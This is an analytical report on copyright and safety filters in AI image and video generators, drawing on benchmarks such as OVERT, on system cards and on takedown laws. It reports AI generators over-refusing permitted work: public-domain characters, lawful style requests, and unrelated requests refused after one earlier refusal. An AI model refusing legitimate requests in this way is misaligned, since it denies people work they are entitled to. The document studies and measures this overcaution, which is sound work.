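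VN.ai sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding more copying. Its parent company, ARCOS Labs (2026), advertises that it has delivered forensic reports to studios and talent agencies, and it promises to side with creators and rights holders.

Failing "at least once" also doesn't show that a filter fails often. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts gets through. A ranking is more informative, but Film Pro doesn't give the number of prompts or explain how VN.ai chose them.

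The report's two most striking percentages measure brand safety. Midjourney v8.1 put characters in unsuitable scenes for 37% of text prompts, and the Chinese developer MiniMax's H3 model did so in 55% of cases when making a video from a supplied picture. Neither figure measures how often protected characters appear, since a harmless portrait of Batman would copy the character without breaking a brand-safety rule. The figures also aren't comparable with each other, because H3 only has to animate the character if the supplied picture already shows it, while Midjourney has to draw the character from words.

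VN.ai also found that Seedance had improved noticeably since the studios sent their warning letters. This finding is useful because ByteDance has published no failure rates. It supports the view that the letters led to a better filter, although ByteDance had other reasons to improve it.

### Characters in the public domain

Some refusals go further than copyright law. In October 2025, when OpenAI tightened Sora 2's rules, 404 Media found that the app refused Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula. All three are in the public domain in the United States, so anyone there may copy them. A. A. Milne's first book of Pooh stories appeared in 1926, and *Steamboat Willie*, the cartoon that made Mickey Mouse famous, dates from 1928.

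OpenAI had some reason to be careful, because later versions of these characters are still protected. Disney's Pooh wears a red shirt that he doesn't wear in the 1926 book, and Mickey first appeared as the sorcerer's apprentice in *Fantasia* in 1940. The copyright in Universal's 1931 film *Dracula* lasts until the end of 2026. Other countries have different rules, and in Britain E. H. Shepard's drawings of Pooh are protected until the end of 2046 because he died in 1976.

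A filter that measures resemblance can't easily separate the public-domain Mickey Mouse of 1928 from the copyrighted Mickey of 1940. Both have the same round ears, so their embeddings are likely to be similar. To allow only the earlier version, a developer would have to record which features belong to which year and train a detector to tell the versions apart. Blocking Mickey altogether is much cheaper, and a company that fears a lawsuit from Disney has little reason to pay for the detector.

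### Living artists' styles

OpenAI's restrictions on individual artists' styles also go further than copyright law. A picture of a bowl of fruit in a living painter's style is normally lawful. When the filter refuses to make one, it is working as the developer intended, so the refusal isn't a detection error. Hoag and colleagues didn't test styles, so their study gives no comparable refusal rate.

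Supporters of stronger protection accept that the law does not currently protect artistic style. Louise Pentland, Adobe's chief legal officer, said that no existing legal framework can defend artists against AI imitation of their style. Her statement appeared in a press release from Representative Beth Van Duyne's office about the CREATOR Act, a bill to restrict AI imitations of artists' work.

Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) argues that a single prompt can produce masses of imitations within seconds, at no cost and without the artist's consent. This is a good reason to think style refusals prevent some harm, because a painter who spends a week on each picture can't compete on price with thousands of imitations. But one backer of the bill says it targets unauthorised commercial use, while a generator that refuses the artist's name also blocks a student who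 only wants to study the style.

### Parody and other fair uses

A parody has to resemble its target for people to get the joke, so a filter that scores resemblance will tend to give the highest scores to the parodies that evoke the original most clearly. Raising the threshold for refusal would block fewer parodies but let through more ordinary copies.

Fair use also depends on facts that aren't in the picture, such as how it is used, so the same image could be infringing on a magazine cover but lawful in a museum. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph. It ruled against the foundation on the purpose of licensing the portrait to a magazine, but gave no opinion on other uses of Warhol's Prince series, such as display.

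Current image models also make the opposite mistake, allowing content they should refuse, for a similar reason. *A Safety Report* (2026) tested Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 against rules drawn from regulations. Nano Banana Pro complied with the rules in about 66% of cases and Seedream 4.5 in about 58%. Both reliably suppressed nudity but missed intellectual property infringement. The report attributes this to the models' difficulty in inferring the legal context of a request from the pixels.

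A language model that reads the prompt could take a stated purpose into account. But anyone can type "as a parody", so trusting those words would give users an easy way around the filter. Honest users may also not yet know how they will use an image, since one made as a joke for friends can later be printed on a T-shirt.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

If few requests infringe copyright, most of a copyright filter's refusals can be mistakes, as with OpenAI's classifier for sexual images. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 1% of which would infringe, and its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. The filter would refuse 585 requests, 495 of them by mistake. These figures are invented, but the filter's error rates are slightly better than that classifier's.

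Of the 100 infringing requests, the filter stops 90. Of the 9,900 others, it stops 495. That makes 585 refusals, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are correct. In general:

share of refusals that are correct = *b* × *c* / [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

Here *b* is the share of requests that infringe, *c* is the share of infringing requests that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of non-infringing requests that it wrongly blocks. The table keeps *c* at 90% and varies *b* and *f*.

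| Requests that infringe | 5% of others stopped | 1% of others stopped | 0.1% of others stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

The share of refusals that are mistakes depends heavily on what people ask for. In Sora 2's first days, when SpongeBob and Pikachu filled the app, perhaps 10% of requests would have infringed, and a third of this filter's refusals would have been mistakes. Once users learn that such requests fail, they might make so few that only 0.1% of all requests infringe. Then 98% of refusals would be mistakes, even though the filter would be just as accurate and would have discouraged infringement.

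Using several filters makes false alarms more common if any one of them can refuse a request. If four independent filters each wrongly stop 5% of harmless requests, together they stop 19%. A developer can reduce false alarms by refusing a request only when two filters agree. Suppose a second, independent filter checks only the 585 flagged requests and confirms 90% of the infringing ones and 20% of the others. The service then refuses 81 infringing requests and 99 others, so 45% of its refusals are correct, but it misses 19 infringing requests instead of 10.

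Nobody outside the companies knows the values of *b* and *f*. Hoag and colleagues couldn't measure *f* because their benchmark contains no prompts for ordinary plumbers or invented superheroes. Measuring it requires harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones, which the OVERT benchmark uses.

### The rights holders' reply

Rights holders can object that this arithmetic counts all mistakes equally. A user who is wrongly refused can reword the prompt, try another service or draw the picture by hand. If a picture of Elsa gets through, it can spread to millions of people, and Disney has to find it before asking anyone to remove it. Out of every 10,000 requests, the example filter misses 10 infringing ones. At 10 million requests a day, it would let through 10,000 infringing pictures daily, although it would also refuse 495,000 harmless requests.

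The Sony figures support the rights holders' view that filters are generally too weak. On average, the fourteen generators refused 12% of the prompts and produced something recognisable for 34%. Nelson Chu, who founded VN.ai, blames commercial motives, saying that famous characters attract users and make them more willing to pay.

The argument about unequal harms is convincing for Elsa, because Disney owns her and a leaked picture can do the company real damage. It doesn't justify refusing to generate the 1928 Mickey, whom anyone may copy. But Disney benefits from that refusal, because the public-domain Mickey competes with the version it still owns. It so has little reason to help developers tell the two apart, even though it has the best records of when each of Mickey's features first appeared.

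## How safety restrictions differ from copyright restrictions

Copyright filters and safety restrictions have different origins, and generators have enforced some of them much more strictly than others.

### Where the safety restrictions came from

The restriction on child sexual abuse material has the strongest legal basis. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appear to show children, because it covered images made without any child. The next year Congress passed a narrower law that covers obscene drawings and computer-generated images indistinguishable from photos of a real child. Federal law requires a company that finds such material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but doesn't require the company to search for it.

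According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which describes the first version of its video generator, the company uses a tool from the non-profit Thorn to compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI rejects and reports confirmed matches. It also uses another Thorn program to look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet.

Company rules against non-consensual intimate imagery came before most laws against it. The policy on OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page barred all adult content, which ruled out sexual fakes of real people. When the model appeared in 2022, a few states, including Virginia and California, had laws against such fakes, but publishing them did not become a federal crime until the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Public pressure grew after sexual fakes of Taylor Swift received tens of millions of views on X in January 2024, and again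 two years later when xAI's Grok undressed women in photos on request.

Restrictions on deceptive images of public figures are mostly company policy, and OpenAI has changed its policy repeatedly. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a ban on the likenesses of celebrities and politicians, intended to limit deception. In February 2024, a year of many elections, OpenAI and 19 other companies pledged to work against deceptive AI election content. The first Sora's filter for such content caught 98% of the deceptive requests in a test of about 500 synthetic prompts. But in March 2025, OpenAI stopped blocking adult public figures in GPT-4o's image generator. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, calls the new policy much more permissive than DALL·E's. Six months later, OpenAI blocked public figures again in Sora 2.

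No change in federal law explains these reversals. More than twenty states have laws on deceptive election fakes, but these laws mostly apply to the people who publish the fakes, and a federal judge struck down one of California's in 2025 on free-speech grounds.

American law has even less to do with restrictions on graphic violence. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, so a ban on pictures of fictional violence would have little chance of surviving in court. OpenAI's 2022 rules, reproduced in Grimm's *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), required DALL·E 2 images to be "G-rated", the film rating for all ages. OpenAI also filtered the training data, which removed about 5% of it, including many harmless images, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. For DALL·E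 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

### Complaints, permission and mistakes

The table compares copyright in famous characters with the four safety restrictions, based broadly on American law.

| | Famous characters | Child sexual abuse material | Intimate fakes of adults | Deceptive images of public figures | Graphic violence |
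|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who complains | Studios, publishers | Victims, police, child-protection groups | The person shown | The person shown, voters, journalists | Viewers, parents |
| Who can sue or prosecute | The copyright owner | Prosecutors, victims | Prosecutors, often the person shown | Sometimes the person shown | Usually nobody |
| Does permission solve it? | Yes | Never | Yes, if that adult agrees | Not if viewers are still deceived | Nobody to ask |
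| List of known items | Characters' names, registered works | Fingerprints of known files | Only files already reported | Names of famous people | None |
| How clear the boundary is | Unclear, because of fair use | Fairly clear, but age can be hard to judge | Clear once identity and consent are known | Depends on context | Matter of degree |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal | A lost parody | A lost family picture | A lost artistic nude | Lost satire | A lost war or horror scene |
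| Cost of a miss | Lost sales or fees | Lasting harm to a child | Humiliation, blackmail | Misled voters | Distress |

Permission can matter for both copyright and safety restrictions, but it does not always resolve a safety concern. A studio's permission makes a picture of its character lawful. A politician can agree to appear in a fake video of a huge rally, but the video may still mislead voters. Companies can also refuse to generate content that a person has agreed to appear in. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) states that users may put themselves in videos, but that additional classifiers check those videos for nudity, graphic violence and signs of fraud.

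A list of blocked names can cover Batman and the president, but it doesn't protect a schoolgirl whose classmate uploads her photo, because she isn't on the list.

Developers can grade violence and nudity by severity, whereas a character is either on a list of restricted characters or not. *InGuard*, the research guardrail from Alibaba, blocks the worst sexual and gory prompts and alters milder ones to produce a safe picture. For copyright, it has only its list of five characters, and it treats other protected characters, such as Luffy from the manga *One Piece*, as harmless.

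The costs of the two kinds of mistake determine how cautious a filter should be. Let *p* be the probability that a picture is forbidden, *M* the harm from letting a forbidden picture through, and *W* the harm from refusing a permitted one. Refusing causes less expected harm when:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If wrongly allowing a request is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the filter should refuse whenever the probability of a violation is above 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

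To protect children, OpenAI accepted that Sora would wrongly refuse many requests. The first Sora would not animate uploaded pictures of realistic children, though it allowed non-sexual cartoons of children. In OpenAI's test, the classifier used to enforce this rule missed 34 of 1,589 realistic children and wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 drawn or otherwise unrealistic ones. If Sora refused to animate Bart Simpson, the reason might have been child safety rather than copyright.

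Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, a 2025 study, found some evidence that Meta's image model was less likely to refuse requests for "seductive" girls when the girls were Black than when they were White or Asian.

One refusal can also lead to others. In *The Violation State* (2026), researchers began chats with an apparently copyright-related request, which the system refused. It then refused 116 of 120 unrelated image requests in those chats, including a request for a picture of a coffee cup in all 30. In chats without the first request, it refused none of 40 requests.

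### OVERT's nine categories

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares refusals across subjects using 4,600 benign prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. Most of the benign prompts began as harmless questions that language models were likely to refuse, which Google's Gemini turned into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote the prompts from scratch. The researchers kept only prompts that another model refused often enough, so the benign set is deliberately difficult. Gemini then rewrote some of the benign prompts as harmful ones, for example by changing a bloody dagger in a production of *Macbeth* to a blood-soaked dagger beside a body.

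The researchers tested five systems in May 2025 or earlier. DALL·E 3 counts as two of them because they used it through both OpenAI's developer interface (API) and ChatGPT. They added a separate safety checker to Stable Diffusion and set FLUX to its strictest level. They sampled 200 benign prompts per category, or 100 for ChatGPT. Each cell gives the refusal rate for harmful prompts, then for benign prompts, in per cent.

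| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 (API) | DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' privacy | 58.5 / 36 | 55 / 7.5 | 93 / 88 | 10 / 14.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Organisations' information | 33.3 / 17.5 | 76.8 / 22 | 94 / 91 | 5.1 / 3 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Copyright | 14.5 / 9.5 | 34.5 / 5.5 | 72 / 47 | 11.5 / 3 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 23.2 / 13 | 16 / 11 | 60 / 28 | 58.8 / 34.5 | 1 / 0 |
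| Self-harm | 54 / 18 | 74.2 / 9 | 57 / 10 | 92.4 / 35 | 6.1 / 4 |
| Sexual content | 100 / 68 | 98.5 / 34 | 100 / 36.5 | 99.5 / 62 | 16.5 / 7.5 |
| Illegal activities | 58.9 / 48 | 48.7 / 42.5 | 67 / 74 | 58.4 / 72.5 | 0 / 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 34.7 / 19.5 | 57.8 / 20 | 75 / 57 | 58.3 / 12.5 | 1.5 / 2.5 |
| Violence | 60 / 32.5 | 53.5 / 15 | 69 / 34 | 97 / 86.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Average | 48.6 / 29.1 | 57.2 / 18.5 | 76.3 / 51.7 | 54.6 / 35.9 | 3 / 2 |

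Averaged over the five systems, copyright had the lowest refusal rate of all nine categories for both harmful and benign prompts. The systems refused about 27% of harmful copyright prompts and 13% of benign ones, compared with 83% and 42% for sexual content. Across the systems, refusal rates for harmful prompts ranged from 0 to 72% for copyright and from 16.5 to 100% for sexual content. For benign prompts, they ranged from 0.5 to 47% for copyright and from 7.5 to 68% for sexual content.

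Part of the difference comes from what the filters check for. FLUX1.1 Pro checks finished pictures for content such as nudity and violence, so it refused nearly all harmful violent prompts but few involving copyright. Stable Diffusion's checker compares pictures with a list of mostly sexual concepts, so it had almost no way to recognise infringement.

Safer systems also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Refusals could be erratic too. ChatGPT and FLUX refused more of the benign prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones, and both refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling but accepted a realistic version. When Gemini reworded the benign prompts in this category, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

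The copyright results are less certain than the others because the boundary between acceptable and infringing requests is unclear. The researchers checked Gemini's labels on 100 prompts per category and agreed with 82% of those for copyright, the lowest share in the benchmark, compared with 93% for sexual content. OVERT also treats educational use as fair use, which is often but not always correct. Up to 24.5% of the benign copyright prompts produced pictures that at least two of three AI judges classified as harmful, so some refusals counted as mistakes may have been justified.

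### Whether copyright causes most refusals

OVERT is evidence that copyright is not the main cause of refusals. Four of the five systems refused at least 98.5% of harmful sexual prompts, but only ChatGPT refused more than half of the harmful copyright prompts.

ChatGPT is an exception, and an important one because so many people use it. It refused 47% of benign copyright prompts, compared with 36.5% for sexual content. The same image model, accessed through the developer interface, refused only 5.5% of the copyright prompts. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter policies to the general public.

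OVERT may also understate how often copyright filters refuse, because some of its prompts ask for things like educational games with "well-known copyrighted characters" without naming any. Three of the generators tested by Hoag and colleagues refused about 80% of prompts that named a character.

A refusal rate also doesn't show how many refusals a subject causes, because that depends on how often people request it. A hypothetical service might receive 500 requests for infringing pictures and 100 for forbidden sexual ones. At OVERT's average rates, it would refuse about 130 requests over copyright and 83 over sexual content. Copyright would cause more refusals, even though each sexual request was about three times as likely to be refused.

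Copyright refusals may also be easier for users to recognise. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* reports that ChatGPT cited a policy on "specific copyrighted content" when it refused to make a Studio Ghibli version of the *Abbey Road* cover. Users cannot tell from a vague message about content policy whether copyright was the reason.

### Newer tests

Cheng and colleagues tested the systems in OVERT before Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, and those systems are now old. Copyright refusals may have become more common since, but the newer tests don't repeat the comparison.

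The closest study is *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images rather than generate them. Child sexual exploitation and self-harm triggered the most refusals in almost every model family, while intellectual property was among the categories that triggered the fewest. This agrees with OVERT, but the result may not apply to image generators, because a model that describes a picture of Batman creates much less legal risk than one that draws him.

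Current generators refuse far fewer requests when a picture looks harmless but would help someone do harm. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators with 669 prompts for images such as fake records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. The generators refused 2.45% on average, and the strictest, GPT Image 2, refused 5.38%. The benchmark covers ten kinds of risk, including fraud, violence and sexual exploitation, but not copyright.

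Google's Nano Banana refused 2.7% of the harmful requests in this test and 11% of the requests for characters, celebrities and logos in the test by Hoag and colleagues. The prompts differ too much for a precise comparison, but the result shows that safety restrictions aren't always stricter than copyright filters. Better detection is possible. Existing safety detectors caught at most 44% of a sample of the harmful pictures, but a language model that checked several conditions separately caught 91%, with no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures.

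Some refusals fit neither category well. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44% of prompts about race and 30% of those about religion. It repeatedly refused a neutral prompt about Bangladesh's social environment for women. GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3% of all requests. Nano Banana 2 refused just 3% of the harmful requests that Zhu and colleagues tested, so a generally strict policy doesn't explain its high rates for race and religion.

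### What OpenAI tested in Sora 2

The system card that OpenAI published with Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 doesn't mention copyright. Outside testers tried to get Sora 2 to produce content involving sex, extremism, self-harm, wrongdoing, violence and political persuasion. They also tested the rules on likeness and young users.

OpenAI then ran thousands of prompts from such testing through a version of the model trained not to refuse, and measured how well its filters sorted the resulting videos. The table shows error rates calculated from OpenAI's scores.

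| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The self-harm filter missed the fewest unsafe videos and blocked the most harmless ones, as one would expect if OpenAI considered missed self-harm videos especially harmful. The filters also missed fewer sexual videos when the videos involved a real person's likeness. OpenAI treats likeness as a safety matter in the card, under the same heading as deception.

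A missing score doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored a risk. Child sexual abuse material isn't in the table either, although the card has a section on child safety. OpenAI couldn't lawfully have a model generate such videos to test a filter. That legal barrier doesn't apply to videos of Batman, and OpenAI presumably had a character filter to test at launch.

Earlier cards did cover copyright. *DALL·E 2*, from the newsletter year2049, lists copyright and trademarks among the risks OpenAI identified for that model in 2022. The DALL·E 3 card describes measures against copying but gives no test results for them. In the card for the first Sora, OpenAI prohibited content that violates intellectual property rights and described a language-model filter that could identify "third-party content", but gave no test results for the filter. The equivalent list of prohibited uses in the Sora 2 card omits intellectual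 property.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has the same omission. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images from deliberately difficult prompts broke OpenAI's rules, and the filters caught 658 of those 685. OpenAI also added a restriction on dangerous biology after an expert judged that a few test images could help a novice make harmful substances. Its own testing led to that safety restriction, whereas it tightened Sora 2's rules on characters only after rights holders complained.

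OpenAI may regard copyright as a matter for licences and lawyers, not safety staff. It also has a legal reason to say little about it, because Warner Bros. could use a published failure rate for Batman in a lawsuit. The cards are therefore good evidence of how OpenAI publicly classifies risks, but not of how much work it puts into copyright filters.

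## Whether copyright filters get reused against other harms

Reuse means that somebody builds a tool or rule for copyright and later applies it to another harm. This has happened several times in legislation and on websites that host users' uploads. But developers of image and video generators mostly built safety systems first and then extended them to cover copyright.

### Fingerprints of known files

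Hash matching is the oldest technology that companies use against both copyright infringement and other harms. The simplest kind of hash, or fingerprint, changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel, but a perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture does. PDQ, a perceptual method Facebook released in 2019, reduces a picture to 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of these. Facebook suggested treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match, which catches copies that somebody has compressed or lightly edited.

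| Year | System | First use | Link to an earlier copyright tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Napster's song fingerprints | Copyright | – |
| By 2006 | AOL's exact matching of email attachments | Child sexual abuse images | None known |
| 2007 | YouTube's Content ID | Copyright | – |
| 2009 | PhotoDNA | Child sexual abuse images | None known |
| 2016 | Database shared by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube | Terrorist images and videos | Partial |
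| 2021 | StopNCII | Intimate images of adults | None known |
| 2025 | YouTube's likeness detection | AI fakes of video creators | Direct |

The systems that detect child abuse images don't seem to descend from copyright filters. AOL was already matching abuse images when YouTube launched Content ID in October 2007, seven months after the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion. Two years later, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA specifically for photographs of abuse, and Microsoft gave it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

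The evidence of reuse is better for terrorist material. In June 2016 Reuters reported that YouTube and Facebook had quietly begun to block Islamic State videos automatically, with technology originally developed to find copyrighted videos. That December the two companies joined Microsoft and Twitter in announcing a shared database of fingerprints. But Farid had also been promoting a system for extremist material that built on his work on PhotoDNA. The database therefore drew on both copyright enforcement and child protection.

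YouTube's likeness detection is the clearest case. It is built on Content ID and searches new videos for AI imitations of a person's face, much as Content ID searches for a film. The person can then ask YouTube to remove a fake. To enrol, people had to supply an identity document and a short video of themselves. YouTube first offered the service to creators who already earned money on the site, so a schoolgirl without a channel could not use it at that stage.

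StopNCII, by contrast, serves anyone over 18 who fears that an intimate picture will spread. The person's own phone or computer calculates the fingerprint, and participating sites receive only the fingerprint, not the picture. Film studios don't need this protection because they can give YouTube a copy of the film. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, directs victims to StopNCII in advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

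Hash matching is less useful to a generator than to a hosting site because it checks images against a list of known ones, and a newly generated picture isn't on any list, whether it shows Mario or a fake nude of a classmate. A hosting site can add the fake to its list only after someone has found and reported it.

### Moderation systems that began with safety

Concept erasure, which changes a model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen subject, was used for both copyright and safety from the start. Gandikota and colleagues erased artists' styles and nudity in the same 2023 paper. Four months earlier, Schramowski and colleagues had published Safe Latent Diffusion, a related method first used for safety. It steers images away from nudity, violence and similar content as the model generates them.

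A developer can't simply reuse the settings that erased an artist's style, because erasing nudity means changing different weights. Erasure also can't protect most victims of sexual fakes, because the model never learned a private person's name or face. The person making the fake supplies a photo of the victim instead.

Filters on finished pictures were also first used for safety. Stable Diffusion came with one in 2022, and Rando and colleagues found that it compared each picture with 17 hidden concepts, all sexual. A developer could have added "Mickey Mouse" to that list with little work. OpenAI restricted sexual and violent pictures and pictures of public figures in DALL·E 2, also in 2022. It described its measures against copying artists and characters for DALL·E 3 in 2023.

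Moderation models also covered other harms before intellectual property. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released in December 2023 to classify text as safe or unsafe, originally had six categories, including violence, sexual content and self-harm. Meta added intellectual property in the second version, in April 2024, when it adopted a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. The consortium's own test that month listed intellectual property as a hazard but included no prompts for it. Its fuller benchmark, AILuminate, began testing for it in December 2024 as one of twelve categories.

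Meta reported that the second version of Llama Guard missed about 10% of the unsafe text about intellectual property in an internal test, compared with 23% for sexual content, 27% for child exploitation and 28% for self-harm. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of safe text in each category. A request for pirated films is easy to spot from its wording. Llama Guard read only text, so these figures don't show that it could recognise Batman in a picture. With the third version, Meta warned that judging intellectual property may require up-to-date factual knowledge and recommended more complex systems where accuracy matters.

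Google's Gemini API, which other companies' software uses to access Google's models, has separate codes for the two kinds of refusal. One code means that the system stopped an image for safety, and another that it stopped an image for "recitation", Google's word for output too close to existing material. A customer can learn from the codes why an image was stopped, but not whether the same program makes both decisions.

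Copyright filters in generators may have borrowed from safety systems, which fits the dates better than the claim that copyright filters were reused against other harms. Before releasing Sora 2, for example, OpenAI had assembled a set of filters that built on the first Sora and incorporated measures from DALL·E and GPT-4o's image generator. They included a model trained to reason about content policies, which checked finished videos. A developer with such a model can add a rule about characters to its existing policies, although the model still has to recognise the characters. The studios suing Midjourney make a similar assumption when they argue that a company able to block nudity could also block Buzz Lightyear.

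Copyright enforcement can also improve filters for other harms. If a company improves a shared checking model because Disney complained, the model may also catch more sexual fakes. Showing that this has happened would require error rates for sexual content from before and after a copyright upgrade, with nothing else changed. OpenAI's published results for Sora 2 date from its launch, just before the company tightened its rules on characters, so they provide only the "before" figures.

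### Copyright notices and the Take It Down Act

Victims of intimate-image abuse used copyright law to get pictures taken down long before Congress passed a law to help them. Someone who takes a selfie normally owns the copyright in it, so she can send a takedown notice under section 512 to any site that hosts it. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, a 2024 study by Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested how well this worked on X. The researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented people, then reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks.

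The likely reason is that a site that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its protection from damages, whereas X's nudity rule was only its own policy. The experiment is very good evidence that a complaint channel built for rights holders can work against another harm. However, it was a small test of one site, and the researchers could honestly claim to have made the pictures, which a real victim often can't do. If her former partner took the photo, he owns the copyright. If a stranger generated a fake from a picture her mother took, any claim probably belongs to her mother.

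The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) removes that obstacle by giving the person shown the right to complain. The rest of the procedure closely resembles section 512. A notice must contain a signature, enough information to find the picture, a statement that the person believes in good faith that it is not consensual, and contact details. Copyright owners must supply equivalents of all four. As under copyright law, a platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

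The Take It Down Act also differs from Section 512 in some large ways. Section 512 requires a site to act "expeditiously", while the Take It Down Act sets a 48-hour deadline. The Act also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", a task well suited to hash matching. Because "identical" is narrow, a platform could argue that it may leave up a cropped version until somebody reports that one too.

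The FTC enforces the duty to remove pictures, and a violation can cost a company more than $50,000. The person who posted the picture has no right under the Act to contest its removal, so a site usually risks no penalty for removing too much. It will therefore sensibly delete anything doubtful.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the platforms' duties began on 19 May 2026 and apply to those that host user-generated content and make it public. A public feed of generated videos, like the one in Sora's app, would presumably count. A picture that a generator returns privately to one user hasn't been published on a platform, so there is nothing to take down. The Act's criminal provisions also concern publishing such pictures or threatening to publish them. None of these duties requires a developer to refuse the prompt.

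Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what a victim can do if 48 hours pass without a removal. The FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announced a December session for librarians. These steps help victims find the complaint channel, but they don't show how many requests platforms receive, how many they meet in time or how many lawful pictures they delete. The Michigan experiment showed that a complaint form can achieve nothing. Repeating it now would directly test whether the Act has closed the gap between the two channels.

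### Denmark's bill

Denmark's government wants to use copyright law against deepfakes, which are realistic digital imitations of real people. In 2025 it published a draft that would add protection for everyone's appearance and voice to the Danish Copyright Act, which already protects authors and performers. The new protection would still be a likeness right, even though it would be in a copyright statute.

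The Danish government presented a bill on deepfakes in October 2026, following a broad political agreement from June 2025. The bill would still allow satire, parody, and political or social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Somebody has turned a picture of the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video without her consent. She hoped the law could take effect at the new year and wants it to make the big technology companies remove illegal deepfakes quickly, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

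The bill still needed parliament's approval on 8 October, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). In December the lawyer Peter Gustav Olson was already describing a new regime in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026), whose subtitle calls it "a new copyright-based tool" for takedowns under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article is sponsored content from the law firm where Olson is a partner, so he has an interest in presenting the tool as useful.

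How much the copyright label adds is debatable. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to accept notices about any kind of illegal content. Once Denmark makes a deepfake illegal, a person could use that procedure to report it, whichever statute contained the ban. But copyright law gives individuals a familiar kind of right that they can enforce without waiting for the police. Platforms also have staff and forms for copyright complaints, and the Michigan results suggest they take those complaints seriously.

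Like the Take It Down Act, the Danish bill is mainly about sharing. A generator could make the imitation, but the victim would have no claim until somebody posted it.

### The NO FAKES Act

Of the three laws, the American NO FAKES bill borrows the most from copyright law and is the furthest from taking effect. Senators introduced the current version on 20 May 2026. It would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had been one of four senators who raised concerns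 in committee, mostly about free speech.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains both the original wording, introduced in May, and the wording the committee replaced it with before sending the bill on. The details below come from the May version.

The bill would require websites that mainly host users' uploads to register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints, as they already do for copyright. They would have to remove a reported fake and any later upload with the same digital fingerprint. This goes further than section 512, which leaves the rights holder to report each new copy. The definition of a fingerprint, which the committee kept, requires near certainty that two different files won't be confused, so the system would catch copies of a known fake but not a new fake of the same person.

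Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes a counter-notification process, modelled on the one in copyright law, as the most significant change in the 2026 bill. Earlier drafts gave people no formal way to contest the removal of material they had posted. The new process is more demanding than the copyright version because they must sign on paper in front of a notary.

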